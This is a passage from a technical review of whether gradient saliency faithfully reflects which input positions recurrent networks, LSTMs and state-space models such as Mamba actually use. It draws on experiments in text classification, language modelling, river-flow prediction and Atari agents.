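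Deleting the highest-scoring words first from sentences that the BiLSTM had classified correctly reduced accuracy fastest when the scores came from LRP. A second test deleted the lowest-scoring words first from sentences that the BiLSTM had misclassified, to see whether this would correct the mistake. LRP did best again, because the words it scores most negatively count against the right class. Squared gradients did worse than random deletion.

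Arras and colleagues explain that the words with the lowest squared gradients seem to have no influence on the decision. They count this against the gradient because it fails to find the words responsible for the mistake. The result is still encouraging here, because a low gradient is supposed to mean that a word has little influence, and in this BiLSTM it usually did. The test isn't conclusive, since it counts only the deletions that correct the class and ignores smaller changes in the output.

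Arras and colleagues also found that, for every class except neutral, the second half of the sentence received most of the total score. In a BiLSTM, fading alone should favour both ends of the sentence about equally. They suggest that reviewers tend to put their verdict at the end. If so, the uneven scores may well reflect what the network uses.

Deleting single words can do harm for the wrong reason. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, found that removing an irrelevant word sometimes lowered the predicted probability a lot because it broke the grammar. They therefore deleted whole clauses. They took 142 reviews made of two parts joined by "but", added up the word scores in each part, deleted the part with the higher total and recorded the average fall in the predicted probability:

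| Method | GRU | LSTM | Bidirectional GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency, L2 norm | 0.272 | 0.243 | 0.068 |
| Gradient×input | 0.301 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.113 |
| REAT without forgetting | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.114 |
| REAT | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.196 |

REAT, their own method, takes what each step adds to the hidden state and multiplies it by the share that the later gates let through. The version without forgetting assumes that each step's contribution survives in full to the end. Allowing for forgetting improved the results in all three networks, which suggests that part of the fading with distance is real.

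A bias towards late words may have helped gradient saliency in the two networks that read from left to right. In a sentence such as "the story may be new, but the movie isn't funny", the second part usually decides the verdict, so a method that favours late words regardless of their content would choose the right part by accident. Gradient saliency achieved 87% and 76% of the fall that REAT did in those two networks, but only 35% in the bidirectional network, where its scores should favour the end less.

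Other differences between the networks could also have caused this. Du and colleagues could have checked by comparing against a baseline that always deletes the second part, or by testing sentences where the first part determines the sentiment, such as Li and colleagues' "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting".

### Gradients as a yardstick for attention

Other researchers used gradients to test attention weights. Many BiLSTM classifiers have an attention layer, and people often read its weights as a measure of each word's importance. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if this were right, the weights should agree with other measures of importance. They compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a word is deleted.

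They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For BiLSTMs, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across tasks and classes. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. They also showed that very different attention weights often led to almost the same prediction, and concluded that attention weights don't explain predictions.

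Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to the second part. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights directly, for one text at a time, without showing that any trained network would produce the changed weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to produce different weights and found it harder to move far from the originals. They also gave attention weights to a simple model that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes notes, that model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.753 with the BiLSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.503 with the weights trained to be different. So the BiLSTM's weights contained useful information about the words.

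But they found the comparison with gradients convincing and did not challenge it. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) made the same comparison, again found only a modest correlation for its BiLSTM, and noted that gradients are also difficult to interpret. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) goes further, questioning in its subtitle why anyone would use attention as an explanation when saliency methods exist.

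If attention is judged against a biased gradient measure, low agreement between the two doesn't tell us which one is wrong. Suppose a network uses an early word and a late word equally, and attention gives them equal weight while the gradient fades for the early one. The rankings disagree because of the gradient, but anyone who treats the gradient as the standard will conclude that attention is wrong. Madsen and colleagues point out more generally that a correlation with another measure is no evidence either way unless that measure is known to be faithful. In their own test, attention scored higher than the gradient norm on all eight BiLSTM tasks, although the difference was small on some.

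Jain and Wallace also held the attention weights fixed when they computed their gradients, so the gradients left out any effect a word had by changing how much attention it or another word received. If "not" mattered mainly because it shifted attention to the word after it, its gradient would understate its importance.

A bias in the gradients can't be the whole reason they disagree with attention. Leave-one-out scores don't involve derivatives, and they correlated with attention about as poorly, with average τ between 0.05 and 0.44. Their correlation with the gradients was higher, by more than 0.2 on average. This makes it less likely that fading gradients caused the low correlations, though it doesn't prove the gradients right, because leave-one-out shares the faults of all removal tests. A simpler reason may be that each hidden state of a BiLSTM contains information about neighbouring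 words, so the attention weight on a state isn't a weight on one word.

### Position bias that removal scores can't detect

Kamp and colleagues tested removal scores on the transformers described in the first section, which were trained on random tokens with random labels. They already knew that the explanations for these models favoured certain positions. They trained ten copies each of BERT and the newer ModernBERT on three kinds of random sequence, and recorded which token each of six explanation methods ranked highest.

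Position bias here is the distance between a method's choices and an even spread over the 20 positions, from 0 for none to 1 for the maximum. For BERT, plain gradient saliency had a bias of 0.39, 0.53 and 0.44 on the three kinds of sequence, the highest of the six methods each time. Integrated gradients had 0.15, 0.11 and 0.23. Plain gradients also differed most from the other methods in five of the six combinations of model and data.

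Lexical bias, a preference for certain tokens, didn't follow the same pattern. On average, ModernBERT had no more position bias than BERT, but it had more lexical bias on all three kinds of sequence. An explanation that treats positions evenly can therefore still favour a full stop over a comma for no good reason.

They then calculated sufficiency and comprehensiveness on sequences of distinct punctuation marks. Both scores were close to zero for every method and did not distinguish plain gradient saliency from the rest, even though it had by far the strongest position bias in BERT. The models had learned nothing that helped them predict the labels, so the probability of the correct label changed almost not at all, whichever tokens were removed.

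Although these were transformers, the same would hold for a recurrent network that hasn't learned its task. For example, the LSTM that barely learned the early block of signal had little accuracy to lose, so a removal test would have given its saliency map a score near zero wherever the saliency fell. We can interpret such a score only if we also know how well the network performs on intact inputs.

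## Which positions recurrent networks use

Removal tests start from a saliency map, but researchers can also measure directly which positions a network relies on, by moving the evidence to a known position or by replacing the words at each position in turn. They can then compare the results with the gradients.

### Reviews surrounded by irrelevant text

Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when should you pool?*, did this for BiLSTMs that classified texts of more than 100 words. The texts were film reviews from IMDb, business reviews from Yelp, Amazon product reviews in 20 categories and Yahoo answers on ten topics. The BiLSTM joined the final states of its two halves, so the middle words were furthest from the output. For comparison, they trained networks that pooled the hidden states of all steps.

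In one experiment they added random Wikipedia sentences to every training text, so that two thirds of the words were irrelevant. The original text stood at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. With 10,000 training examples, the networks reached these accuracies (in per cent):

| Position of the review | IMDb: BiLSTM | IMDb: attention pooling | Yelp: BiLSTM | Yelp: attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
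| No text added | 86.6 | 89.0 | 93.1 | 93.7 |
| Beginning | 84.5 | 86.9 | 92.0 | 92.9 |
| Middle | 50.3 | 86.7 | 51.4 | 92.5 |
| End | 85.9 | 87.1 | 92.7 | 92.8 |

With the review in the middle, the BiLSTM did no better than always choosing the most common class. The same happened on Yahoo (11.4% accuracy) and Amazon (5.1%). Doubling the number of IMDb reviews to 20,000 left the accuracy at 50.1%. Attention pooling lost only a few points of accuracy, so the reviews still contained enough information to classify them.

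Review length made a large difference. With the original text in the middle and 25,000 training examples, the BiLSTM reached 7.8% on the long Amazon reviews but 51.5% on reviews of fewer than 100 words.

A blank saliency map over the review in the middle would be correct, as it would for the LSTM that failed to learn the early block of signal. But this doesn't tell us much about networks that have learned their task. Maini and colleagues tested such networks by training BiLSTMs on ordinary texts and adding the Wikipedia sentences only at test time. Adding them at both ends did more harm than adding the same amount at one end, which is consistent with the network relying on both ends. This evidence is limited, though, because some of the loss must come from diluting the review with unfamiliar text. Mean pooling gives every position the same weight, and networks that used it also lost a lot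 of accuracy.

Their most direct test replaced five consecutive words at a time with a token for unknown words, moving through the text from beginning to end. For a text $s$ with correct class $y$, the effect at each position is

$$\delta_t = \big|\log P(y \mid s) - \log P(y \mid s \text{ with five words at } t \text{ replaced})\big|$$

In Yahoo answers of 400 to 500 words, replacing words near either end changed the BiLSTM's output much more than replacing words in the middle. These effects were scaled within each text before being averaged over texts. The pooled networks showed no such pattern on the same answers, so the uneven reliance is a position bias of the BiLSTM and can't come from the answers themselves, for example from writers putting their main point first.

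This is close to this report's definition of use, although real text is unlikely to contain five unknown words in a row. The curves are scaled, so they show where a network relies on its input but not how strongly. Maini and colleagues still found the bias in texts of only 50 to 60 words, where they replaced three words at a time.

### The gradients in the same networks

Maini and colleagues also measured the norm of the derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to the hidden state, $\lVert \partial L/\partial h_t \rVert$, at every position. This is not the gradient shown in a saliency map. After training on the first 500 IMDb reviews, the norm fell to about $10^{-6}$ in the middle of the text. With pooling, it was almost the same at every position.

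In that BiLSTM, the forget gate's bias started at 1, a common choice that keeps the gate fairly open. When the bias started near 0 instead, the norm in the middle was nearly $10^{-15}$ times the norm at the ends. Multiplying the forget gates together would produce about this much decay. A gate with a bias near 0 has a value of about 0.5. The shortest reviews dominate an average of such tiny numbers, and their middle is about 50 words from either end, which gives a product of about $0.5^{50} \approx 9 \times 10^{-16}$.

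The loss and the hidden state both make this measure different from input saliency. The derivative of the loss shrinks at every position once the network classifies a text confidently and correctly, so the ratio between the middle and the end tells us more than the norm itself. The derivative with respect to the hidden state also leaves out the route through the cell state:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial c_t}\,\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x_t}$$

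A word kept in the cell state could therefore have a large input gradient even if $\partial L/\partial h_t$ were close to zero. This is unlikely so early in training, when the forget gates discard part of the cell state at every step and both terms shrink at the same rate.

With that reservation, the gradients and the replacement test agree, since both are low in the middle and high at the ends. By contrast, the LSTM with a planted middle block used that block while its saliency fell on other positions. The agreement between the gradients and the replacement test is loose, because the gradient norms come from the start of training and the test results come from trained networks. The gradients partly recovered during training, but the networks still relied on both ends.

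### Why training leaves the middle unused

Maini and colleagues attribute the bias to early training, when the gates let almost no gradient through to the middle of the text and only the words near the ends affect how the weights change. The network can often fit its training data from those words alone. The loss is then close to zero, so training no longer makes the gates carry more gradient.

With 1,000 training reviews, the BiLSTM had almost 100% training accuracy after 200 batches, when the gradient norm in the middle of a review was still about 0.001 times the norm at the end. This ratio rose later, but validation accuracy didn't improve. With attention pooling, the ratio was 3.87 by the time training accuracy reached 95%, compared with 0.005 for the BiLSTM.

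If this explanation is right, more data should help, because a network can't fit thousands of reviews from a few words each and has to keep learning while its gates improve. On ordinary IMDb reviews, the BiLSTM was 11 points behind attention pooling with 1,000 examples (64.7% against 75.7%) but less than 2 points behind with 20,000. When the reviews were placed in the middle of Wikipedia text, even 20,000 examples made no difference, which is harder to explain. The Wikipedia text at the ends doesn't predict the label, so the network may have fitted the training set by memorising words that happened to appear there. This is a guess, because Maini and colleagues don't report training accuracy for that experiment.

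Small training sets also biased the BiLSTM towards the start of its input. Trained on 1,000 IMDb reviews, each with Wikipedia text added on one side, it reached 67.6% accuracy when the review came first and 53.5%, barely above chance, when the review came last. Maini and colleagues suspect that the padding added to the right of shorter texts contributed. One would expect the opposite bias from an LSTM that reads only from left to right, so even for ordinary bidirectional LSTMs, it isn't safe to assume a bias towards the end.

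A vanishing gradient doesn't always stop a network from learning, as Jiang (2026), in *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models*, demonstrates with artificial tasks. Jiang measured how much of the norm of the gradient from the last few losses survived on its way back through about 895 steps:

| Task | Share of the norm that survived |
|---|---|
| Follow a fixed finite-state machine | about 0 |
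| Follow a machine described at the start of the sequence | 1.05 |
| Recall values paired with given keys | 0.82 |

The model could learn the fixed machine even though the gradient vanished, because it received the correct answer at every step and never needed a distant loss. On the recall task, however, a model trained without any gradient across boundaries spaced 128 steps apart stayed at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for ordinary training. Classifying reviews with a BiLSTM resembles the recall task, since the only loss comes after the whole text, far from words in the middle.

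Jiang's result also gives a reason not to infer from a gradient's norm whether the network uses an input. In Jiang's example machine, an input of 0 always leads to state B and an input of 1 always leads to state A, so only the latest input matters and a vanished gradient for earlier inputs is correct. If the machine tracked parity instead, every input would matter, but a network that stored the parity by latching could have the same vanished gradient.

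### How far back LSTM language models look

A language model predicts every next word, so it receives a loss at each step, like the model that learned the fixed machine. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) measured how much of the preceding text such a model uses. They trained a standard three-layer LSTM on newspaper text (Penn Treebank) or Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2) and altered the context only at test time. They measured the effect with perplexity, which rises as the model gives less probability to the words that actually follow.

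First they cut the context off after the most recent $n$ words. Perplexity came within 1% of its value with unlimited context at about 150 words for the newspaper text and 250 for Wikipedia. Changing the size of the network, the dropout rate or the number of steps of backpropagation made no visible difference to this range. The LSTM had been trained on stretches of about 70 words, so it used words from further back than the training gradient had ever travelled. (The latch discussed earlier has the same ability to hold a bit for longer than the sequences it learned from.)

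The amount of context needed varies widely around the average, depending on the word being predicted. Cutting off everything beyond the last 50 words had little effect on predictions of frequent words, but predicting infrequent words took more than 200 words of context. Predicting determiners such as "the" took only about ten.

Khandelwal and colleagues then shuffled words without removing any. Shuffling a stretch of 20 words had a large effect within the most recent 20 words and very little effect further back. Shuffling everything more than 50 words back had no effect. But replacing those distant words with other text from the training set raised the loss, so the LSTM still used the identity of those words, but not their order.

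The network also seems to have used distant words as a rough guide to the topic. For words that had already appeared in the text, but only more than 50 words back, removing the earlier occurrences raised perplexity by 2%, while removing all the distant text raised it by 12%. For words that had appeared within the last 50 words, removing the earlier occurrences raised perplexity by almost 9%, and removing the distant text raised it by about 3.5%.

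A low saliency score for one distant word may therefore be accurate even where the distant text as a whole matters. Many words indicate the same topic, so replacing any one of them changes little. An occlusion map of single words would also fade at this distance, even though occlusion doesn't use gradients.

These figures describe what the trained LSTM used, not how much context the task requires. Khandelwal and colleagues call their losses upper bounds, because an LSTM trained on altered text would probably handle it better. Their own model's perplexity rose by 25% when they cut the context to 13 words, whereas they cite an earlier LSTM, trained on contexts of that length, that was only about 8% worse than one with unlimited context. The figures also can't separate the model's reliance on recent words from a property of the language, in which recent words predict more. *Whole-Piece Training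 for Symbolic Music Language Models via Full-Horizon Compressed Recurrence* (2026) proposes a related test that leaves the input unchanged. The test resets the recurrent state partway through a piece of music and measures the change in loss on what follows.

### What the state gradients add

*State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis* used derivatives of the cell state to analyze newspaper text from the same source. The largest singular value and the sum of all singular values fell sharply over roughly the first five words, but were still measurable after more than 20. If this decay showed the range of the network's memory, that range would be far shorter than the 150 words that Khandelwal and colleagues found.

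Part of the gap comes from the networks. The one in the state-gradient paper had a single layer of 256 cells and was trained on sequences of 50 words, and the paper tracked delays only up to about 30 words. But the measure also tends to underestimate long-range memory, because the paper averages the derivatives over all positions in the corpus before computing the singular values. If a word raises some entry of the state in half of the contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, depending on the words in between, the average derivative is 0 even though the word affected the state every time. Such cancellation should become more common with longer delays.

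The two studies agree more closely on what kind of information survives. The largest singular value fell more slowly than the sum, so at longer delays a growing share of what remained lay in a single direction of the embedding space. This is consistent with the LSTM keeping a few general properties of distant words and losing the rest. For example, the difference between common and proper nouns survived a little better than the difference between singular and plural, except at the word itself. A noun's number matters mostly for the next verb, so it is less useful to retain for long.

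However, these measurements concern the network's state, which can carry information that the network doesn't use for a prediction. Showing that the network uses the information requires showing that changing it changes the output.

### Recency in state-space models

Since state-space models have no squashing function between states, one might expect gradients and use to agree more closely. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, examined both. They define the influence of the input at step $s$ on the output at step $t$ as the size of the derivative, which is gradient saliency for a single layer, and prove that it fades exponentially:

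$$\left|\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s}\right| = O\big(e^{-\kappa (t-s)}\big), \qquad \kappa = \Theta\big(\log(1/f_{\max})\big)$$

Here $f_{\max}$ is the largest retention value in the layer and must be below 1. The theorem covers Mamba, a widely used state-space model that computes its retention from the current token.

How much this matters depends on how close $f_{\max}$ is to 1, so the measurements are more informative than the theorem. In Mamba models of several sizes, the logarithm of the influence fell roughly linearly with distance, before and throughout training. Since the decline was present before the models had seen any text, it can't come from the text alone.

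Wang and colleagues then tested whether networks also make less use of earlier input. They hid a false statement in a long document and had language models retrieve it. Mamba-Codestral, with 7 billion parameters, did better when the statement was near the end than when it was near the beginning. Mistral, a transformer of about the same size, did equally well wherever the statement was. This is evidence that Mamba-Codestral has a position bias in the same direction as the fading gradient.

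They also trained small networks to classify 32-by-32 images read as a sequence of 1,024 pixels, and added random noise to the first or last 32 pixels (the top or bottom row). The accuracies are percentages:

| Network | No noise | Noise in first row | Noise in last row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4 | 65.8 | 12.6 |
| RWKV | 47.4 | 46.6 | 15.0 |
| H3 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 56.9 |
| Transformer | 58.0 | 44.7 | 53.5 |

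H3 is an earlier state-space model, and RWKV is a recurrent language-model design with a similar linear update. Mamba's accuracy fell to 12.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Losing the information in the bottom row can't explain so large a fall, because that row is usually background. The noise must have disrupted the state just before the network read it out. The effect of a change to the first row had 992 more pixels in which to fade before the readout.

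A variant of this experiment avoids the objection by using more plausible inputs. Wang and colleagues replaced a quarter or nearly half of an image's pixels with pixels from a picture of a horse and counted how often the network then classified the image as a horse. The state-space models did so far more often when the replaced pixels were at the end of the sequence than at the beginning, while the transformer did so about equally often in both cases. The state-space models therefore relied more on late pixels, and a saliency map that faded towards the beginning would have correctly shown which end mattered more.

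Fixing one entry of the state at a retention of exactly 1, as a test of whether the decay limits what a model can use, raised accuracy from 36.0% to 56.4% in a two-layer Mamba. The model had to recall values from 256 key-value pairs.

### State-space models that favour early inputs

Wang and colleagues regard recency as inherent in these models, whatever their weights. Their theorem doesn't go that far, because an upper bound still allows transient amplification, a rise with distance before the fall. Take a layer with two state entries, with retentions of 0.999 and 0.99, and an output equal to the first minus the second. An input $k$ steps back then has an influence of

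$$0.999^k - 0.99^k$$

The influence is 0 for the latest input and 0.009 for the input one step back, and it peaks at 0.70 for the input 255 steps back. The first item in a sequence of 256 would therefore have the most influence. Both retentions are below 1, as the theorem requires.

Trained models can favour the start of a sequence. In *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, Morita (2025) trained a single layer of S4, an earlier state-space model, to read a list of random numbers and then decide whether each of a series of numbers had been in it. The model was most accurate on numbers from the beginning of the list. Because the numbers were random, it could not have learned to favour the start from patterns in human writing. An LSTM trained on the same task was equally accurate at all positions, so recency isn't a fixed property of LSTMs either.

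*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) tested recall in Falcon Mamba, a large language model with 7 billion parameters. The model was given lists of up to 128 short sentences, such as "Mike likes Sara", and then asked to complete one of them. Accuracy was highest for sentences at the beginning and end of the list and lowest in the middle. Inserting random tokens before the question lowered accuracy, especially for the last sentences, which suggests that recalling them depended on a short-lived memory.

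For the early sentences, the researchers looked for channels, the separate recurrences within a layer, that barely forget. They multiplied the retention values over the whole list and selected channels in which more than 70% of the state entries kept at least 0.7 of their initial contents. These channels were few and concentrated in certain layers. Blocking them at the first sentence sharply reduced recall of that sentence, while blocking the same number of random channels had little effect.

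The product of a channel's retention values is the derivative of its last state with respect to its first. This gradient-like quantity identified parts of the network that the recall of early items depends on, and an intervention confirmed this dependence. Averaging over all channels could hide the few that hold the early input.

*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry et al., 2025) removed the effect of word meaning by repeating one token several times among random tokens. For each earlier repetition, the study measured the probability that the model would predict the token that came after it when it reached the last repetition, averaged over 5,000 random prompts. A Falcon Mamba model favoured tokens that came after early repetitions, while Mistral favoured those after late ones. But across four transformers and three recurrent models, the study found no pattern that separated the two families.

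They also scored the recurrent models' channels by gradient times activation, the internal counterpart of gradient×input. Removing the top-scoring 5 to 10% of channels weakened recall more than removing random channels. The scores therefore contained information about which channels mattered, but this doesn't test whether gradients rank positions correctly.

### Inputs that the network never stores

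A recurrent network may ignore a distant input either because the input has decayed in its state or because the network never wrote it there. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, gave two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a name to look up, followed by a phone book of hundreds of entries. Because the name came first, a model needed to remember only one number, yet accuracy fell as the phone book grew. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

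The difference came from a gate that controls how much of each token enters the state and how quickly the old contents fade. Yarden and colleagues copied the gate values for the ten digits of the number from a run with the word "target" into a run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked phone book, and copying the values in the other direction lowered it to that of the unmarked one. Increasing the gate values for those digits brought accuracy close to 100%, while reducing them brought it close to zero.

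In the unmarked phone book, the models did identify the relevant entry, but this information took nearly ten layers to become fully readable from the token representations and several more to show up in the gates. By then the number had passed through layers that should have stored it.

Yarden and colleagues did not compute saliency maps, but the gate that admits a token also scales the derivative of the state with respect to that token. A nearly closed gate should therefore give the digits a low gradient, which would be accurate because the model hardly uses them. Opening the gate should increase both the gradient and the model's use of the digits, at least until the output saturates. Their experiments cover only Mamba-2 and an artificial phone book, so other causes may dominate in ordinary text.

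## Saliency from recurrent networks in science and applied work

Hydrologists train LSTMs to predict a river's flow from months of past weather, then use gradients to find out which days mattered. The resulting scores can be wrong about the river because they misrepresent the network, or because the network predicts well without having learned how the river works.

Rivers are a good test case for vanishing saliency because snow that falls in November may not reach the river until April. Saliency scores that always faded with distance in time would not reflect that delay.

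### How many days of weather matter

In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) trained one small LSTM for each of two American river basins. In the first basin, 56% of the precipitation fell in freezing weather, and in the second none did. Each LSTM received five daily weather measurements for the past 365 days and predicted the river's flow on the last day. The researchers computed integrated gradients with 1,000 points on the path and added up the scores for each day. Starting from the oldest day, they found the first change of more than 0.002 between one day's total and the next, and counted everything after it as having influenced the prediction.

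In the snowy basin, the count was below 10–20 days in summer, grew through the winter and stayed at 140–150 days while the snow melted. In the snow-free basin, it ranged from 10–15 days in summer to about 120 late in the wet season. So integrated gradients recovered the influence of early inputs, across far more steps than in most of the tests on text or artificial data. A bias that depended only on distance would shorten the count equally in every season, so it couldn't produce this pattern.

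The steady count in the snowmelt figure is weaker evidence that the LSTM was using the whole winter than Kratzert and colleagues took it to be. A 145-day window reaches back to mid-November from 10 April, but only to mid-January from 9 June. To cover the whole winter in June, the window would have had to grow to about 205 days. The LSTM may have stopped relying on the early winter, or it may still have used those months while their scores fell below the threshold.

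The threshold also makes the number of days hard to interpret. Suppose the score for the weather $k$ days back has the size $A e^{-k/\tau}$. It stays above a threshold $\theta$ for

$$k = \tau \ln(A/\theta)$$

days. Doubling every score adds $0.69\,\tau$ days, or about 21 days if $\tau$ is 30, although the balance between old and recent weather hasn't changed. Because their total depends on the predicted flow, integrated gradients also tend to be larger when the river is unusually high. In the snow-free basin the count did rise and fall with the flow. In the snowy basin, however, it grew through the winter while the river was low, so the size of the flow can't be the whole explanation.

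Ley, Bormann and Casper (2023), in *Exploring different explainable artificial intelligence algorithms applied to a LSTM*, compared six methods on a single LSTM for the Ems, a lowland river in Germany fed largely by groundwater. Four used gradients, including plain saliency and integrated gradients, and the other two altered the inputs. All six gave short periods of influence in the wet spring and longer ones in the dry summer and autumn, but the number of days differed between methods. The seasonal pattern therefore seems more reliable than any one count.

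Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they share a source of error. *Developing an explainable deep learning module based on the LSTM framework* puts a gate between the weather data and the LSTM, and uses the gate's values to identify the important variables and time windows in 531 American catchments (the areas that drain into a river). It treats the gate's high correlation with saliency as evidence that the gate is credible. But if the gate multiplies each input, training adjusts it through the same gradient that saliency measures, and hardly changes it where that gradient has vanished.

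Jiang, Bevacqua and Zscheischler (2022), in *River flooding mechanisms and their changes in Europe*, avoided thresholds by summing integrated gradients over two periods, the last 7 days before a flood and the 173 days before that. They trained ten LSTMs for each of 1,077 catchments, averaged the scores and grouped 53,968 yearly flood peaks by their patterns. They identified three causes: recent rain, ground already wet from earlier rain, and snowmelt. Over 70 years, snowmelt floods had generally become rarer and floods from recent rain more common, as one would expect in a warming climate.

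They also report that 90 days of weather would have led to the same conclusions as 180, because very early inputs contribute little in LSTMs. This is a property of the network, so it doesn't show that early weather has little effect on rivers. If an LSTM has trouble learning to use snow from five months ago, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model will understate how much old snow contributes to floods.

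For comparison, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for flash drought forecasting and interpretation*, applied integrated gradients to a transformer that forecasts soil moisture. With a threshold of 0.002 on the scores, they estimated that past soil moisture influenced the forecast for about 16 days on average across the contiguous United States. They found this comparable to earlier estimates from satellite data and physical models. A transformer has no recurrent state for the gradient to fade through, but their estimate still depends on the threshold.

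### Changing the weather

Hydrologists can also give a trained LSTM invented weather and see how the predicted flow responds. Yokoo, Ishida and colleagues (2021), in *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships*, did this for the snowy Ishikari River in Japan. Their LSTM predicted the flow well from a year of daily precipitation and temperature. When they set precipitation to zero and kept the average temperatures, the LSTM still predicted a spring flood, peaking at 558 cubic metres per second, about half the usual level of around 1,100.

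Next they used a smooth yearly temperature curve and added the same amount of precipitation every day from mid-October to mid-March:

| Daily winter precipitation | Peak flow during snowmelt (m³/s) | Share of the added water that reached the year's flow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 663 | 17% |
| 2 mm | 881 | 27% |
| 3 mm | 1,185 | 39% |
| 4 mm | 1,129 | 32% |
| 5 mm | slightly lower | 27% |

The first three rows confirm that the LSTM used past precipitation. Nothing fell after mid-March, so any effect on the later flow had to pass through the network's memory. But the experiment changed the whole winter at once, so it doesn't show whether snow from October affected the flow as much as snow from March. Putting all the precipitation into a single month, and varying which month, would have shown this.

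The LSTM also failed to conserve water. In the training data, the river's flow amounted to about 87% of the precipitation, far more than any share in the table. Above 3 mm a day, more snow even led to a smaller flood. Part of the predicted flood evidently came from the temperature, which told the network the time of year. (Two years without any precipitation are unlike anything in the training data, so the 558 is less reliable than the effect of adding a few millimetres.)

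This makes the day counts of Kratzert and colleagues harder to interpret, because the counts combine all five weather measurements. The winter months could have influenced their LSTM's predictions partly because it used winter temperatures to infer the time of year.

Shortcuts of this kind seem to be common. Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, examined 672 North American catchments where an LSTM predicted flow well, and measured how its predictions respond over time to an isolated pulse in one weather variable. In over 70% of the rain-fed catchments, a short rise in temperature went with higher predicted flow even without rain. In snowy catchments, the LSTM often used potential evapotranspiration, a measure of how much water the air could take up, as a stand-in for snowmelt.

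In *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, Kirchner (2026) proposes estimating how river flow responds to rainfall, first from the LSTM's predictions and then from measured flow, and comparing the two estimates. This would test whether the network behaves like the river. Comparing a saliency map with the LSTM's own response would separately test whether the map matches the network's behavior.

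### What agreement with domain knowledge can show

Kratzert and colleagues checked their results mainly against what hydrologists know about snow and rain. They also found that some of the LSTM's memory cells correlated with the snow storage calculated by an established hydrological model. Integrated gradients for the cell with the highest correlation gave precipitation a positive influence and sunshine a negative one, and only at temperatures around or below freezing. These results are consistent with the cell tracking the amount of stored snow.

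The correlation with the snow model is useful because it doesn't depend on gradients. It means the LSTM's state probably contained information about old snow, although it doesn't prove that the prediction depended on that information. However, the cells correlated more strongly with groundwater storage in the basin where groundwater contributes less to the river, which Kratzert and colleagues say they can't explain.

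The contrast between seasons is good evidence that distance alone does not determine the scores. It is weaker evidence that the scores are faithful, because integrated gradients also depend on how far each input is from the baseline. Kratzert and colleagues scaled their data to a mean of zero and used zeros as the baseline, which presumably represents average weather every day. Cold winter days depart from that average, so even a network that gave every day equal weight would produce scores with a seasonal pattern.

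A mismatch between a saliency map and expert knowledge is just as hard to interpret. A hydrologist might reject a map that attributes a river's rise to warm weather when there was no rain. For many of the catchments that Bayati and colleagues examined, such a map would correctly show what the network used, and the fault would lie in the network. Researchers who keep only the explanations that agree with what they already know will tend to choose the ones that hide a network's shortcuts.

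Domain knowledge is most useful for deciding what to test. Snow physics suggests that last winter's weather should affect river flow much more in April than in August. To test whether the LSTM had learned this, one could replace November's weather with that of another November and compare how much the predicted flow changes in April and in August. Kratzert and colleagues had about 13 years of test data to draw replacements from. Real weather from the same season is a more plausible input than zeros.

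In medicine, too, a doctor can judge whether a saliency map of a patient's record looks sensible, but not whether the network relied on the highlighted entries. In removal tests by Madsen and colleagues, the gradient norm did well on hospital notes about diabetes but did barely better than random removal on notes about anaemia. Finding the diabetes maps convincing would therefore have given doctors no reason to trust the anaemia maps.

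### Game-playing agents with memory

For agents that play video games, researchers can control both what the agent sees and what it needs to know. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied agents that process each frame with a convolutional network and pass the result to an LSTM. They found gradient maps hard to interpret, so they blurred a small region of the current frame and measured the change in the agent's preferences among its possible actions:

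$$S(t,i,j) = \tfrac12\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ gives the action scores before the softmax, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence of frames with the region around pixel $(i,j)$ blurred only in frame $t$.

Greydanus and colleagues compared their blurring method with gradient maps by how the maps look, which tests plausibility. To test the blurring method itself, they trained agents to imitate an expert player and added hint pixels at the top of the frame that encoded the expert's most likely move. Other agents saw random values there. The blur maps clearly distinguished the two groups, although their play looked the same. The maps also helped people judge the agents. Before seeing them, 48.4% of 31 students thought the agent with the hints had the more robust strategy, and afterwards 25.8% did. The researchers report no gradient maps for this test,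 so it doesn't show whether gradient maps would have revealed the hints.

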